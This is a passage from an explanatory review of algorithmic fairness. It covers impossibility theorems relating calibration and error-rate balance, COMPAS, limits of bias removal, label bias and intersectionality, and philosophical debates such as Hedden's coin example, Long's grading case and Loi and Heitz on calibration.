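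2. Split $\mathrm{Cov}(R, A)$ by outcome. The part within outcomes is $B = E[\mathrm{Cov}(R, A \mid Y)]$, which is zero if people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups. The part between outcomes is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,g\,D$. Here $g$ is the average score of people with the outcome minus that of people without it, and $D$ is the group's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it.
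3. The covariance of outcome and group is itself $\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,D$. Substituting gives $C + B = \mathrm{Var}(Y)(1-g)D$.
4. For a score calibrated overall, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)(1-g)$ equals the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between score and outcome.

The result is

$$C + B = \mathrm{MSE} \times \big[P(A=1 \mid Y=1) - P(A=1 \mid Y=0)\big].$$

$C$ is miscalibration within groups and $B$ is error imbalance between groups. Each is a weighted sum of gaps, with more weight where there are many people and the two groups are well mixed. If both are zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, which means perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore a special case.

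The data fix the bracket on the right, but developers can lower the MSE, so a more accurate score leaves less net unfairness to distribute. This helps explain why Bell and colleagues found more room when predictions were better. It also means a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to another, while one that lowers accuracy increases the total.

The earlier example of Groups A and B, with base rates of 50% and 20%, illustrates this. The original tool's FPR is 30% in Group A and 7.5% in Group B. Suppose a developer equalises the error rates by wrongly flagging more people in Group B. To apply the identity, we score each flagged person with the overall outcome rate among flagged people, and each unflagged person with the overall rate among unflagged people.

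| | Original tool | After equalising error rates |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.162 | 0.194 |
| Difference in group share | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Total | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| Share from error imbalance | 35% | 0% |
| Share from miscalibration | 65% | 100% |

The correction removes the error imbalance completely, but miscalibration grows by more than the imbalance shrank.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and on three standard datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model, starting with a single input and adding more. As accuracy improved, the total fell along the predicted line. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, the result mainly confirms that it can be estimated from ordinary samples.

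In their second, more informative experiment, they applied nine correction methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to lower accuracy, so total unfairness grew. A further method penalised imbalance among people who have the outcome. On some datasets it also reduced the imbalance among people without the outcome, but on COMPAS that imbalance reversed to favour the opposite group.

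The total can mislead, however, because the gaps can be positive or negative and so can cancel. Suppose two groups have equal base rates and a model inflates one group's scores. Members of that group score too high given their outcomes, and have the outcome less often than their scores suggest. Both gaps come from the same wrong, but they enter the sum with opposite signs, so the total is exactly zero. Elzayn and Goldin are clear that the arithmetic doesn't make such offsets morally acceptable. A low total shows only that little net unfairness is unavoidable, so an auditor still has to check each gap separately.

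The close link with accuracy also depends on the outcome having two values. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the share of a loan each person repays could be. A tool is given only whether each person will repay more than half, and it scores them 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. If one group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but group membership is unrelated to repayment within each half, the score is calibrated and balanced for both groups, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. Real data will rarely be this tidy, but the example shows that recording outcomes in more detail can sometimes weaken the conflict.

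### What the ways round the theorem give up

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, avoid the conflict by keeping equal error rates and replacing calibration with a weaker condition called spanning. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a group's base rate were 0.25, a model that scored every member above 0.25 would rightly fail, because it would overstate the risk of the group as a whole.

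Spanning does not require most of what makes a score useful as evidence. For example, a tool could have an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 20% in both Group A and Group B, and give flagged people a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. It would meet both conditions, yet 78% of people scoring 0.9 in Group A might have the outcome, compared with 47% in Group B.

Nielsen and Stewart reply that spanning is only a minimum requirement, and that nobody can guarantee both spanning and equal error rates without knowing people's outcomes. But if a developer tossed a coin to give each person a score of 0 or 1, large groups would satisfy spanning and have nearly equal error rates, even though the scores would be worthless. The two conditions therefore need to be combined with at least a requirement of accuracy.

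Reich and Vijaykumar, who calibrate the score and equalise error rates only in the decisions, also tried their method on a simulated lender. They used a US household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. The lender approved only people with scores above about 0.9. Without correction, it approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method brought both figures to 72.7%, kept the scores calibrated and raised the lender's losses by about 3%.

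So some creditworthy people in the more educated group lost out. The approval rate for people who could not repay also rose from 25.5% to 33.9% in the less educated group, because this version equalised only one error rate. Still, both groups did better than under the common policy of deleting sensitive information, which cut approval rates for creditworthy people to 60.3% and 51.8%. The method requires at least rough knowledge of the lender's threshold. It also changes some scores at random, so an applicant could be refused a loan by chance, which would be hard to justify to that person.

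Penn and Patty instead change the base rates by adjusting the rewards for complying with a rule. This often means that the same decision must have different consequences for different groups. Even where equal consequences can make the groups' compliance rates match, the matching rate may be high or low. In one of their examples, compliance starts at 50% in one group and 16% in the other, and a strong enough reward raises both to 84%. In another, it starts at 50% and 84%, and the only equal consequence that makes the groups match penalises compliance and lowers both to 16%.

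## The view that some bias always remains

Some researchers hold that developers can reduce bias but never remove it. They point out that even a system that had to meet only one fairness measure could fail it, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others', records are limited and sometimes wrong, and everyone belongs to more groups than an auditor can check. Most of their results concern disparities, so it takes a separate argument to establish whether the remaining bias is also unjust.

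### Harder cases, limited records and simple models

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proves three theorems about a single measure, the ratio between two groups' average costs. A cost can be any harm that a decision causes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Suppose group $b$ makes up a share $q$ of the population and has an average cost of $a_b$. Let $a$ be the average cost for everyone, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average cost outside group $b$ divided by $a_b$. The two groups' average costs are equal when $\varepsilon = 1$.

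One theorem covers cases where even the best possible rule makes some mistakes in group $b$. The overall cost is a weighted average:

$$a = q\,a_b + (1-q)\,\varepsilon\,a_b.$$

No rule can bring $a_b$ below some minimum $a_b^*$. The overall cost is therefore at least $\varepsilon a_b^*$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1 or less, and at least $(1-q)\,\varepsilon a_b^*$ when it is more than 1.

Suppose a disease is harder to recognise in group $b$, which makes up 20% of patients. The best possible test misdiagnoses 20% of group $b$ and 5% of other patients, or 8% overall. If the hospital insists on the same share of wrong diagnoses in both groups, the overall share must rise to at least 20%. If group $b$ still gets the best test, all the extra mistakes fall on other patients, and nobody in group $b$ benefits.

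This theorem holds for every rule, however much data the developer has. But Than's summary that any rule is "either bad or unfair" is too strong. If the two groups are equally hard to diagnose, the best rule already has equal costs for both. The theorem also depends on what counts as a cost. If a hospital counts only missed cases, it can bring the cost to zero by flagging everyone, and the theorem then sets no limit.

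The same inequality holds for models that are too simple for one group. Suppose the disease causes either very high or very low blood readings in group $b$, but the model can use only one cut-off. It will misdiagnose some members of group $b$ even with unlimited, accurate data. Here $a_b^*$ is the lowest loss that any model of this kind can reach in group $b$, so allowing more flexible models could lower it. The theorem does not capture a related problem, in which a single cut-off would work perfectly for each group but the two groups need different cut-offs. In that case $a_b^*$ is zero, but no model with only one cut-off can diagnose both groups perfectly.

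Limited data can cause disparities even when every record is accurate and a perfect rule exists. Suppose nobody in group $b$ has the outcome, while everyone else belongs to one of 2,000 equally common types. Within each type, either everyone has the outcome or nobody does, and there is no pattern across types. A developer with 1,000 records can learn about at most 1,000 types and must guess about the rest. On average, the model will be wrong about at least a quarter of the people outside group $b$, but it can easily be right about everyone in the group.

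Than's proof uses a construction of this kind, in which the number of types grows with the number of records. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result, showing that for every training method there is some problem on which it fails. For any problem with a fixed number of types, enough records would close the gap. Than presents the theorem as a reason why small groups fare badly, but in the proof the badly served group can be of any size. The formal bound is also weak. It requires only that the average of $\varepsilon$ be at least 1/4 in the worst case, so a model that treated both groups equally, with the fair value of 1, would satisfy it.

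All three theorems assume that inequality should be measured proportionally. Than gives the same reason as Bell and colleagues for using ratios, which is that when errors are rare, a small gap in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. US employment regulators also use a ratio in their four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. But ratios exaggerate tiny differences. If the error rates were 0.01% and 0.0001%, one would be a hundred times the other, although almost nobody in either group would suffer a mistake.

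To limit this effect, Than sets a minimum value for the denominator in the finite-data theorem, then argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. That conclusion is doubtful, because in the same worst case the overall cost stays high whatever the minimum is.

Prediction error also limits what a correction can do. In an experiment in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), a model predicted incomes in California without using race, and a decision rule then closed a gap between groups as measured by those predictions. Measured by actual incomes, the gap shrank from about $19,100 to $6,600, so roughly a third remained. Ten repetitions with different training data gave similar results.

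### Why no finite checklist is enough

Auditors usually compare groups on a list of criteria. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a system that passes every criterion on a finite list still violates some other criterion. Suppose everyone in one group earns 30,000 dollars, while half of another group earns 10,000 and half earns 50,000. The average incomes are equal, but a lender that requires 20,000 would accept everyone in the first group and only half of the second. The auditor could add this comparison to the list, but the groups might still differ in some other way.

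In their geometric proof, Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow, $\delta$, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in this space and measures only the part of the arrow that points in that direction. The groups pass a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to it. Ten criteria cover at most ten dimensions, so the arrow can be at right angles to all of them. But the arrow's own direction is then an eleventh criterion, which the groups fail by the arrow's full length. Unlike the theorems about conflicting measures, this result applies even when base rates are equal.

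Longer lists of criteria do help detect bias. Smola and Smola find that the worst-case undetected difference is smallest when the criteria follow the directions in which the pooled data vary most. On the COMPAS data, two such criteria were enough to make the undetected difference too small to measure. However, these criteria are mathematical combinations of recorded facts, and auditors don't normally use them.

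A statistical difference between groups is not necessarily unfair. The groups might fail a criterion that compares how many applicants have both a long commute and two credit cards, and nobody has a claim to equality in that. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. The problem also disappears when the data can take only a few values. For a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome, each group's base rate and two error rates determine all the counts, so three comparisons cover everything about decisions and outcomes. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that every system is unfair.

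### Removing group information from the data

If the difference lies in the data, a developer can try to remove it by training a program to convert each record into features that don't reveal the person's group. The developer can then build any model on those features. For every such model to have both equal selection rates and equal error rates, the features must have the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same outcome.

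Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, such features are useless for prediction, just as a single score with both properties would be.

Removing part of the information is possible, at a price that Smola and Smola calculate. Call the chance of a flag for people with the outcome, minus the chance for people without it, the signal. Let $S$ be the gap in selection rates between groups, and $E$ the larger of the gaps in those two chances. In each group,

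$$\text{signal} \le \frac{S + E}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

With base rates of 50% and 20%, a developer who allows gaps adding up to 6 percentage points can get a signal of at most 20 points. With base rates only 5 points apart, the same allowance doesn't limit the signal. In tests on three datasets, rules that drew a random threshold for each person, with different odds in each group, reached the limit on signal as long as error rates stayed equal. Most methods for learning fair features fell well short of it. Equalizing error rates didn't reduce the signal for the harder-to-predict group in any of the 30 tests, so any loss of signal was in the other group.

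Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared two kinds of removal on seven prediction tasks, including two with chest X-rays. One makes groups look alike overall, and the other makes them look alike only among people with the same outcome. For their main comparison, the researchers deleted half the positive cases from one group to widen the differences in base rates. The table shows the results on a Dutch dataset, with gaps in percentage points.

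| | No removal | Removal overall | Removal within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| Gap in error rates | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 27 | 63 | 34 |
| Chance of ranking a person with the outcome above one without it | 90% | 71% | 89% |

Overall removal nearly equalised selection rates but made the error rates much less equal and the predictions worse. However, it widened the gap in error rates on only four of the seven tasks, and narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. Removal within outcomes narrowed the gap on six of the seven, but it can hide real differences, for example if patients in one group tend to have more severe disease.

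None of the methods removed the information completely, and the artificial base rates may not resemble those in practice. Still, the results are evidence against treating any information about race or sex in a model as bias. An X-ray model may contain information about a patient's sex simply because the disease it detects is more common in one sex. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair prediction needs.

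### People belong to many groups at once

An audit that compares only racial groups can miss unfairness between women and men. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, points out that ProPublica also found a gap in error rates between women and men in Broward County, similar in size to the gap between Black and white defendants.

Removing bias for one division of people can make it impossible to remove it for another. In one of Stewart's examples, a Black man and a Black woman have the outcome, and a white man does not. An imperfect score that is calibrated for each sex must give both men 0.5 and the woman 1. But the Black man is then the only Black person with a score of 0.5, and he has the outcome, so the score is not calibrated by race. Here, only a perfect score is calibrated by both sex and race.

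The base rates by race in this example are 100% and 0%, which is unrealistic. Stewart has another example with less extreme rates, in which six people are divided by sex, race and sexual orientation, and only a perfect score is calibrated for all three divisions. However, this result depends on the tiny population, because with two copies of each person, an imperfect score can be calibrated for all three divisions too. The examples prove that the conflict can happen, but give little idea of how often it does.

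A more robust problem arises where groups overlap. Stewart imagines seven people. Six have a score of 2/3, and the seventh, a white man without the outcome, has a score of 0. The table shows how many of the six have the outcome.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is calibrated for men, women, Black people and white people, but it is too low for Black women and too high for Black men. These errors would be the same size if every count were multiplied by 1,000.

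A US court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to explain intersectionality, the idea that belonging to several disadvantaged groups can bring its own disadvantage. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in layoffs based on seniority. Five Black women sued. The court let them allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired other women before 1964.

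A score that is calibrated for every combination of race and sex is also calibrated for each race and each sex, so checking calibration in the smallest groups covers the larger ones too. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 people would have about ten people in each on average, too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

Stewart proves that if an auditor checked every possible group, including groups of one, only perfectly accurate scores would pass. A tolerance of five percentage points would barely help, since every score would still have to be within 0.05 of the person's actual outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Few people would demand this. One of the groups would consist of everyone the model had misjudged, who may have nothing else in common.

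### When the records themselves are biased

The results so far mostly depend on recorded outcomes being correct, but in some datasets the records are wrong more often for one group than for another. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as systematic labelling errors that differ between groups, and distinguishes it from general noise.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom commit a crime. Police catch 60% of offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 30% in the other, so arrest records show 120 offenders in the first and 60 in the second. A model trained on arrests learns base rates of 12% and 6%, although the true rate is 20% in both. An auditor who compares its scores with the same records will find them well calibrated. Similar errors can arise when a health-care system uses predicted spending to measure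 illness.

Sampling bias arises instead when the records cover an unrepresentative part of the population. A court can see whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them, and a bank can see who repays only among the people it lends to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much partial records can still show about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

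Label bias may do more damage than a shortage of records. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some positive labels to negative in a disadvantaged group. Models trained on these labels missed many more people in that group who had the outcome, and fairness fell considerably more than when the researchers reduced the group's share of the data.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to inherit bias from its labels when its features reveal group membership. This is a reason to remove some group information, at least when the labels are suspect. The paper also shows that bias can remain even when a model learns from accurate labels.

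### Two assumptions about what records show

Arrest records alone cannot show whether the true offending rates differ between the two neighbourhoods. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offenders whom police catch. Recorded rates of 12% and 6% fit a true rate of 20% in both places if police catch 60% of offenders in the first and 30% in the second. They also fit true rates of 24% and 12% if police catch half of the offenders in each place. More arrest records would make the estimates of 12% and 6% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

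Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two assumptions that can fill this gap. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records closely reflect the qualities that matter for a decision. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same range of those qualities, so any large difference between groups in the records comes from how those qualities were measured.

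The main example is college admissions. If exam scores accurately reflect ability, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores alike. If group differences in scores come from culturally loaded questions, the college should admit similar shares of each group. But equal admission rates would turn away some stronger applicants if the groups did differ in ability, and relying on scores would pass on the exam's bias if the differences came from the questions.

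Better measurement can help only up to a point. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that true reoffending rates are usually impossible to measure, so anyone who uses them as the standard for judging discrimination must make assumptions about them. A survey of crime victims might make one such assumption more plausible, but anyone using the survey would have to assume that it worked equally well in both neighbourhoods being compared.

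A possibility beyond the two assumptions is that groups really do differ, but biased measurement makes the difference look larger. Friedler and colleagues also give "we're all equal" a moral reading. In this reading, applicants from different groups may well differ by the time they apply, but only because of circumstances such as poor local schools, and the college should not hold this against them. Data could show how much schools matter, but could not determine which disadvantages a college ought to disregard.

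Even with accurate records, individual fairness would still be a problem. A college that must admit or reject each applicant needs a cut-off, and Friedler and colleagues prove that such decisions will treat some almost identical people differently. An applicant who misses a place by one exam point may reasonably feel unfairly treated, whatever the college does about fairness between groups.

### Disparity, error and injustice

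People who say that bias is inevitable may mean that no system is free of disparity, of error, or of injustice. The claim about disparity is the easiest to defend, since groups whose data differ in any way will differ on some measure. But by itself that claim has little moral weight. For example, a good model of breast cancer risk gives women much higher scores than men without wronging anyone.

Error is unavoidable in most predictions about people, because the outcomes depend on things that the records leave out. But not every automated decision involves a prediction. A program that starts paying pensions at a fixed age need not make any mistakes if it has the right birth dates.

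Concluding that an error is unjust requires a moral premise, most plausibly that some mistakes wrong people however carefully an institution tried to avoid them. Someone jailed because a score wrongly predicted a crime has lost their freedom for nothing, and if such mistakes are inevitable, so are the wrongs. This argument is persuasive for jail but much less so for film recommendations. Even for jail, a defender of the system can reply that judges also make mistakes, and that justice requires only reasonable care and a way to put mistakes right.

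A system could also be unjust without any disparity or error. If a government accurately identified its critics and jailed them, and critics were equally common in every group, its system would satisfy all three families of fairness measures.

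## The view that one standard is right everywhere

The impossibility theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all the measures that conflict. Some philosophers argue that it doesn't. In their view, fairness may require calibration within groups wherever people use risk scores, but it does not require equal error rates or equal selection rates. A developer who keeps a score calibrated and accepts unequal error rates would then give up nothing that fairness requires, and the error rates that ProPublica reported would not by themselves make COMPAS unfair.

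### Coins in two rooms

The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment in Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. A simple predictor uses each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method is more likely to be right, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

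Hedden puts 20 people in each room and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people, labels of 0.75 | 10 people, labels of 0.6 |
| Heads among them | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted tails | 8 people, labels of 0.125 | 10 people, labels of 0.4 |
| Heads among them | 1 | 4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
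| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Selection rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Ten coins in each room land tails. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for three of them in Room A and four in Room B, so its false positive rates are 30% and 40%. Of the eleven measures Hedden examines, the predictor satisfies only calibration.

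The error rates differ because the labels in Room B are closer to 0.5, which makes those coins harder to predict. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, because half the coins in each room land heads. Giving Room A the same error rates as Room B, without changing the predictions in Room B, would require ignoring many of the labels in Room A. Mistakes in Room A would double from four to eight, and nobody in Room B would gain.

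One fair predictor that violates a measure shows that fairness doesn't always require that measure. Hedden concludes that only calibration within groups can still be necessary for fairness. This is weaker than saying that calibration is necessary, since the predictor in the coin case could not have violated it. The familiar positive argument for calibration is that a score should be the same evidence about a person whatever their group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, the weaker form of calibration.

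Calibration is not enough for fairness either, because fairness may also restrict which facts a predictor uses. Some people think a fair predictor must ignore group membership, but this can conflict with calibration too. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that those in Room A land heads 10% of the time and those in Room B 30% of the time. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. Hedden would rather drop the demand to ignore group membership than drop calibration.

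Violations of the other ten measures may still be evidence of unfairness, for instance by suggesting that a predictor relies on race or a stand-in for it. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* treats every statistical measure this way, including calibration. How much a violation matters then depends on what people know about the system and its task. An auditor who knew how the coin predictor worked would not be concerned by its error rates, but the same rates from a secret formula would be a good reason to investigate.

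### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates with an example about a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each section has 30 papers. In Section 1, 20 deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in Section 1, compared with 40% in Section 2.

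Filbert, a student in Section 2 who deserved an A, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. The teacher would have marked his paper the same way there, and his B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. Filbert can complain that his grade was wrong, but not that the marking was unfair to his section.

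The numbers in the example need a small correction. An A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% in Section 2, so the grades as a whole are not calibrated. If both grades are instead correct 80% of the time in both sections, the false positive rates become about 7% and 47%, so the example still holds and the gap is even larger.

A harder problem is that Long measures risk among everyone who received a B, while Filbert measures it among everyone who deserved an A. If the teacher marks similar papers alike, the false positive rates can differ only because the A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers. This could be chance. But if the students in Section 2 wrote in a dialect that the teacher mistook for poor work, they could reasonably complain about how the teacher judged quality, even if every grade were equally reliable in both sections.

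Long's second argument avoids this problem. Suppose officials give cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Equalizing false negative rates would also mean paying fewer Black defendants or more white ones, because COMPAS already misses a smaller share of Black defendants who are rearrested. Equal error rates seem to protect a disadvantaged group in the bail debate partly because being flagged as high risk there leads to jail.

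Calibration does better on Long's account because miscalibration can hide a difference in treatment. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. The judge then accepts a 20% chance of wrongly detaining a white defendant and a 40% chance for a Black defendant. The effect is the same as openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants.

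### Whether people are like coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden by distinguishing two ways to estimate a probability. Anyone can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant over and over, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate the chance of reoffending from records of other defendants.

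Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They compare a car insurer that bases a driver's premium on that driver's own record with one that bases it on the accidents of other people of the same age and gender. The second insurer may charge a careful driver more because other people were careless. They consider this wrong unless something outweighs it, because it fails to treat the driver as an individual. Preventing serious harm might outweigh that wrong, but fairness could then also require the harm from mistakes to be proportionate across groups, and equal error rates might be the way to ensure this.

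This reply shows at most that equal error rates could be a requirement when predictions use other people's data. Even that is doubtful because of Hedden's second version of the case, in which the people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if it learned everything it uses from other people's records.

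A better reply is that race is not like room membership. A random split of Hedden's 40 people into two rooms of 20 would put exactly these people in Room A about once in 138 billion tries, whereas real groups differ in recorded risk for lasting reasons, including poverty and policing. Hedden accepts that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and affects how people behave, but points out that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. The counterexample doesn't refute the claim that fairness requires them when injustice explains why groups differ, though that requirement would no longer be one standard for every case.

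Other critics question whether any of these measures can show how a system treats an individual. The philosopher Sune Holm defended equal error rates as a way to give people with equal claims equal chances, as a fair lottery does. Castro and Loi object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's error rate is not each member's chance of an error. Many programs always give the same output for the same input. If a person's outcome is also already settled, their chance of a false positive is either 0 or 1, whatever the rate in their group.

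*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) raises a related problem for calibration. Hu imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8, and asks how likely she is to have the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

In Hu's example, the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, since 92.5% of men with a score of 8 have the outcome. Calibration by race therefore doesn't determine what Emily's score means. This is the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory about which of a person's groups should determine that person's probability. Developers can calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration, but Stewart proved that they can't do so for every possible group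 unless prediction is perfect.

Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we wouldn't need calibration as a safeguard, because a judge could look up the rate for that group. Hu also rejects the idea that miscalibration by race automatically means unfair treatment because of race. Emily's score reflects many facts about her together, and a statistic about women or white people can't show which of those facts explains an error.

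These arguments defeat the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for any two individuals. They are less effective against Long's argument about hidden thresholds, which relies only on averages. If judges treat every score of 8 as an 80% risk, they will overestimate women's risk on average and may detain some women they would otherwise release. Hu replies that fairness on average is little comfort to the person in front of the judge, but leaves open whether calibration has some other moral basis.

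### Other candidates for the standard

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal predictive accuracy is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what people should believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to act. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. This difference could mean that someone considers wrongful detention less serious when the defendant is Black.

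Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The coin case supports that caution, since the same threshold produces three false positives for every false negative in Room A and equal numbers of each in Room B.

In *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), David Gray Grant argues for the stronger claim that fair procedure requires a revised version of equal error rates. Any such revision succeeds only if the coin predictor passes it or its defender can explain what is unfair about the predictor.

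Benjamin Eva, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), also rejects calibration. His counterexample is an algorithm that estimates drivers' risk from their credit rating alone. The four groups below are the same size.

| Drivers | Risk score | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

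The scores are not calibrated by age, because a score of 5% overstates risk more for old drivers than for young drivers, and a score of 10% does the reverse. Eva argues that the two errors offset each other, so the algorithm favours neither age group overall. Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, requires any difference between groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Here both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%, so the algorithm meets this requirement.

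Hu doubts that this is fair. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and gains nothing from the algorithm's relative leniency toward old drivers with bad credit. The algorithm also divides young drivers by credit rating, although their credit is unrelated to their accident rate.

Base rate tracking wouldn't remove the original conflict with balance either, because Smola and Smola's version of the theorem covers scores that miss both groups' base rates by the same amount.

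Fabian Beigang tries to keep both sides' measures in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023). Beigang proposes comparing error rates and predictive values among members of each group matched on relevant characteristics, instead of across whole groups. If matching makes the samples equal in risk, their base rates are equal too, so the theorems no longer force the measures to conflict.

Choosing what to match people on is difficult. In the coin case, nobody in Room A has the same label as anyone in Room B, so an auditor who matched people by label would have nobody to compare. An auditor who matched defendants by prior arrests could miss the bias they were looking for, because defendants with similar records may have different histories of offending where policing is uneven.

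### A fair prediction and a fair decision

Even if calibration were the one correct standard for predictions, it wouldn't determine how to use them. A court could detain Black defendants who score above 0.5 and white defendants only if they score above 0.9, and the scores would remain just as well calibrated. It could also use the same scores to decide who gets help with housing. Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions and accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

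Hedden compares this to charging drivers who enter a city at rush hour. The charge reduces traffic, but takes a larger share of poorer drivers' incomes. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, instead of expecting one policy to solve both problems. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate predictor and change how courts use it, or deal with the poverty that contributes to crime. But a company that sells risk scores can't do these things, and Hedden grants that it sometimes has good reason to modify a fair predictor. Hedden therefore thinks it "highly unlikely" that developers should simply aim to satisfy one statistical measure.

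Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, go further and argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which normally involves making one group worse off than another. In their first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation system that gives calibrated scores to women but not to men. Each watches a film if the score is above 0.5. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping it is worth 0. If a viewer has a probability $p$ of liking a film, watching it is worth on average

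$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1.$$

Ann therefore watches only films that are worth her time on average, while Bob's scores mislead him into watching some bad films and missing some good ones. Equal error rates wouldn't necessarily help him. If Bob's mistaken choices are films he has a 10% chance of liking, he loses an average of 0.8 on each, whereas Ann would lose an average of only 0.2 on each if she made equally many mistakes with films she had a 40% chance of liking.

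In the second case, a judge decides on parole by labelling prisoners as high or low risk. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women to make the error rates equal, so a "high risk" label is more reliable for one sex than the other. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. Among people who would not reoffend, men and women then face the same average harm, so the judge does not discriminate even though the labels are not calibrated between groups.

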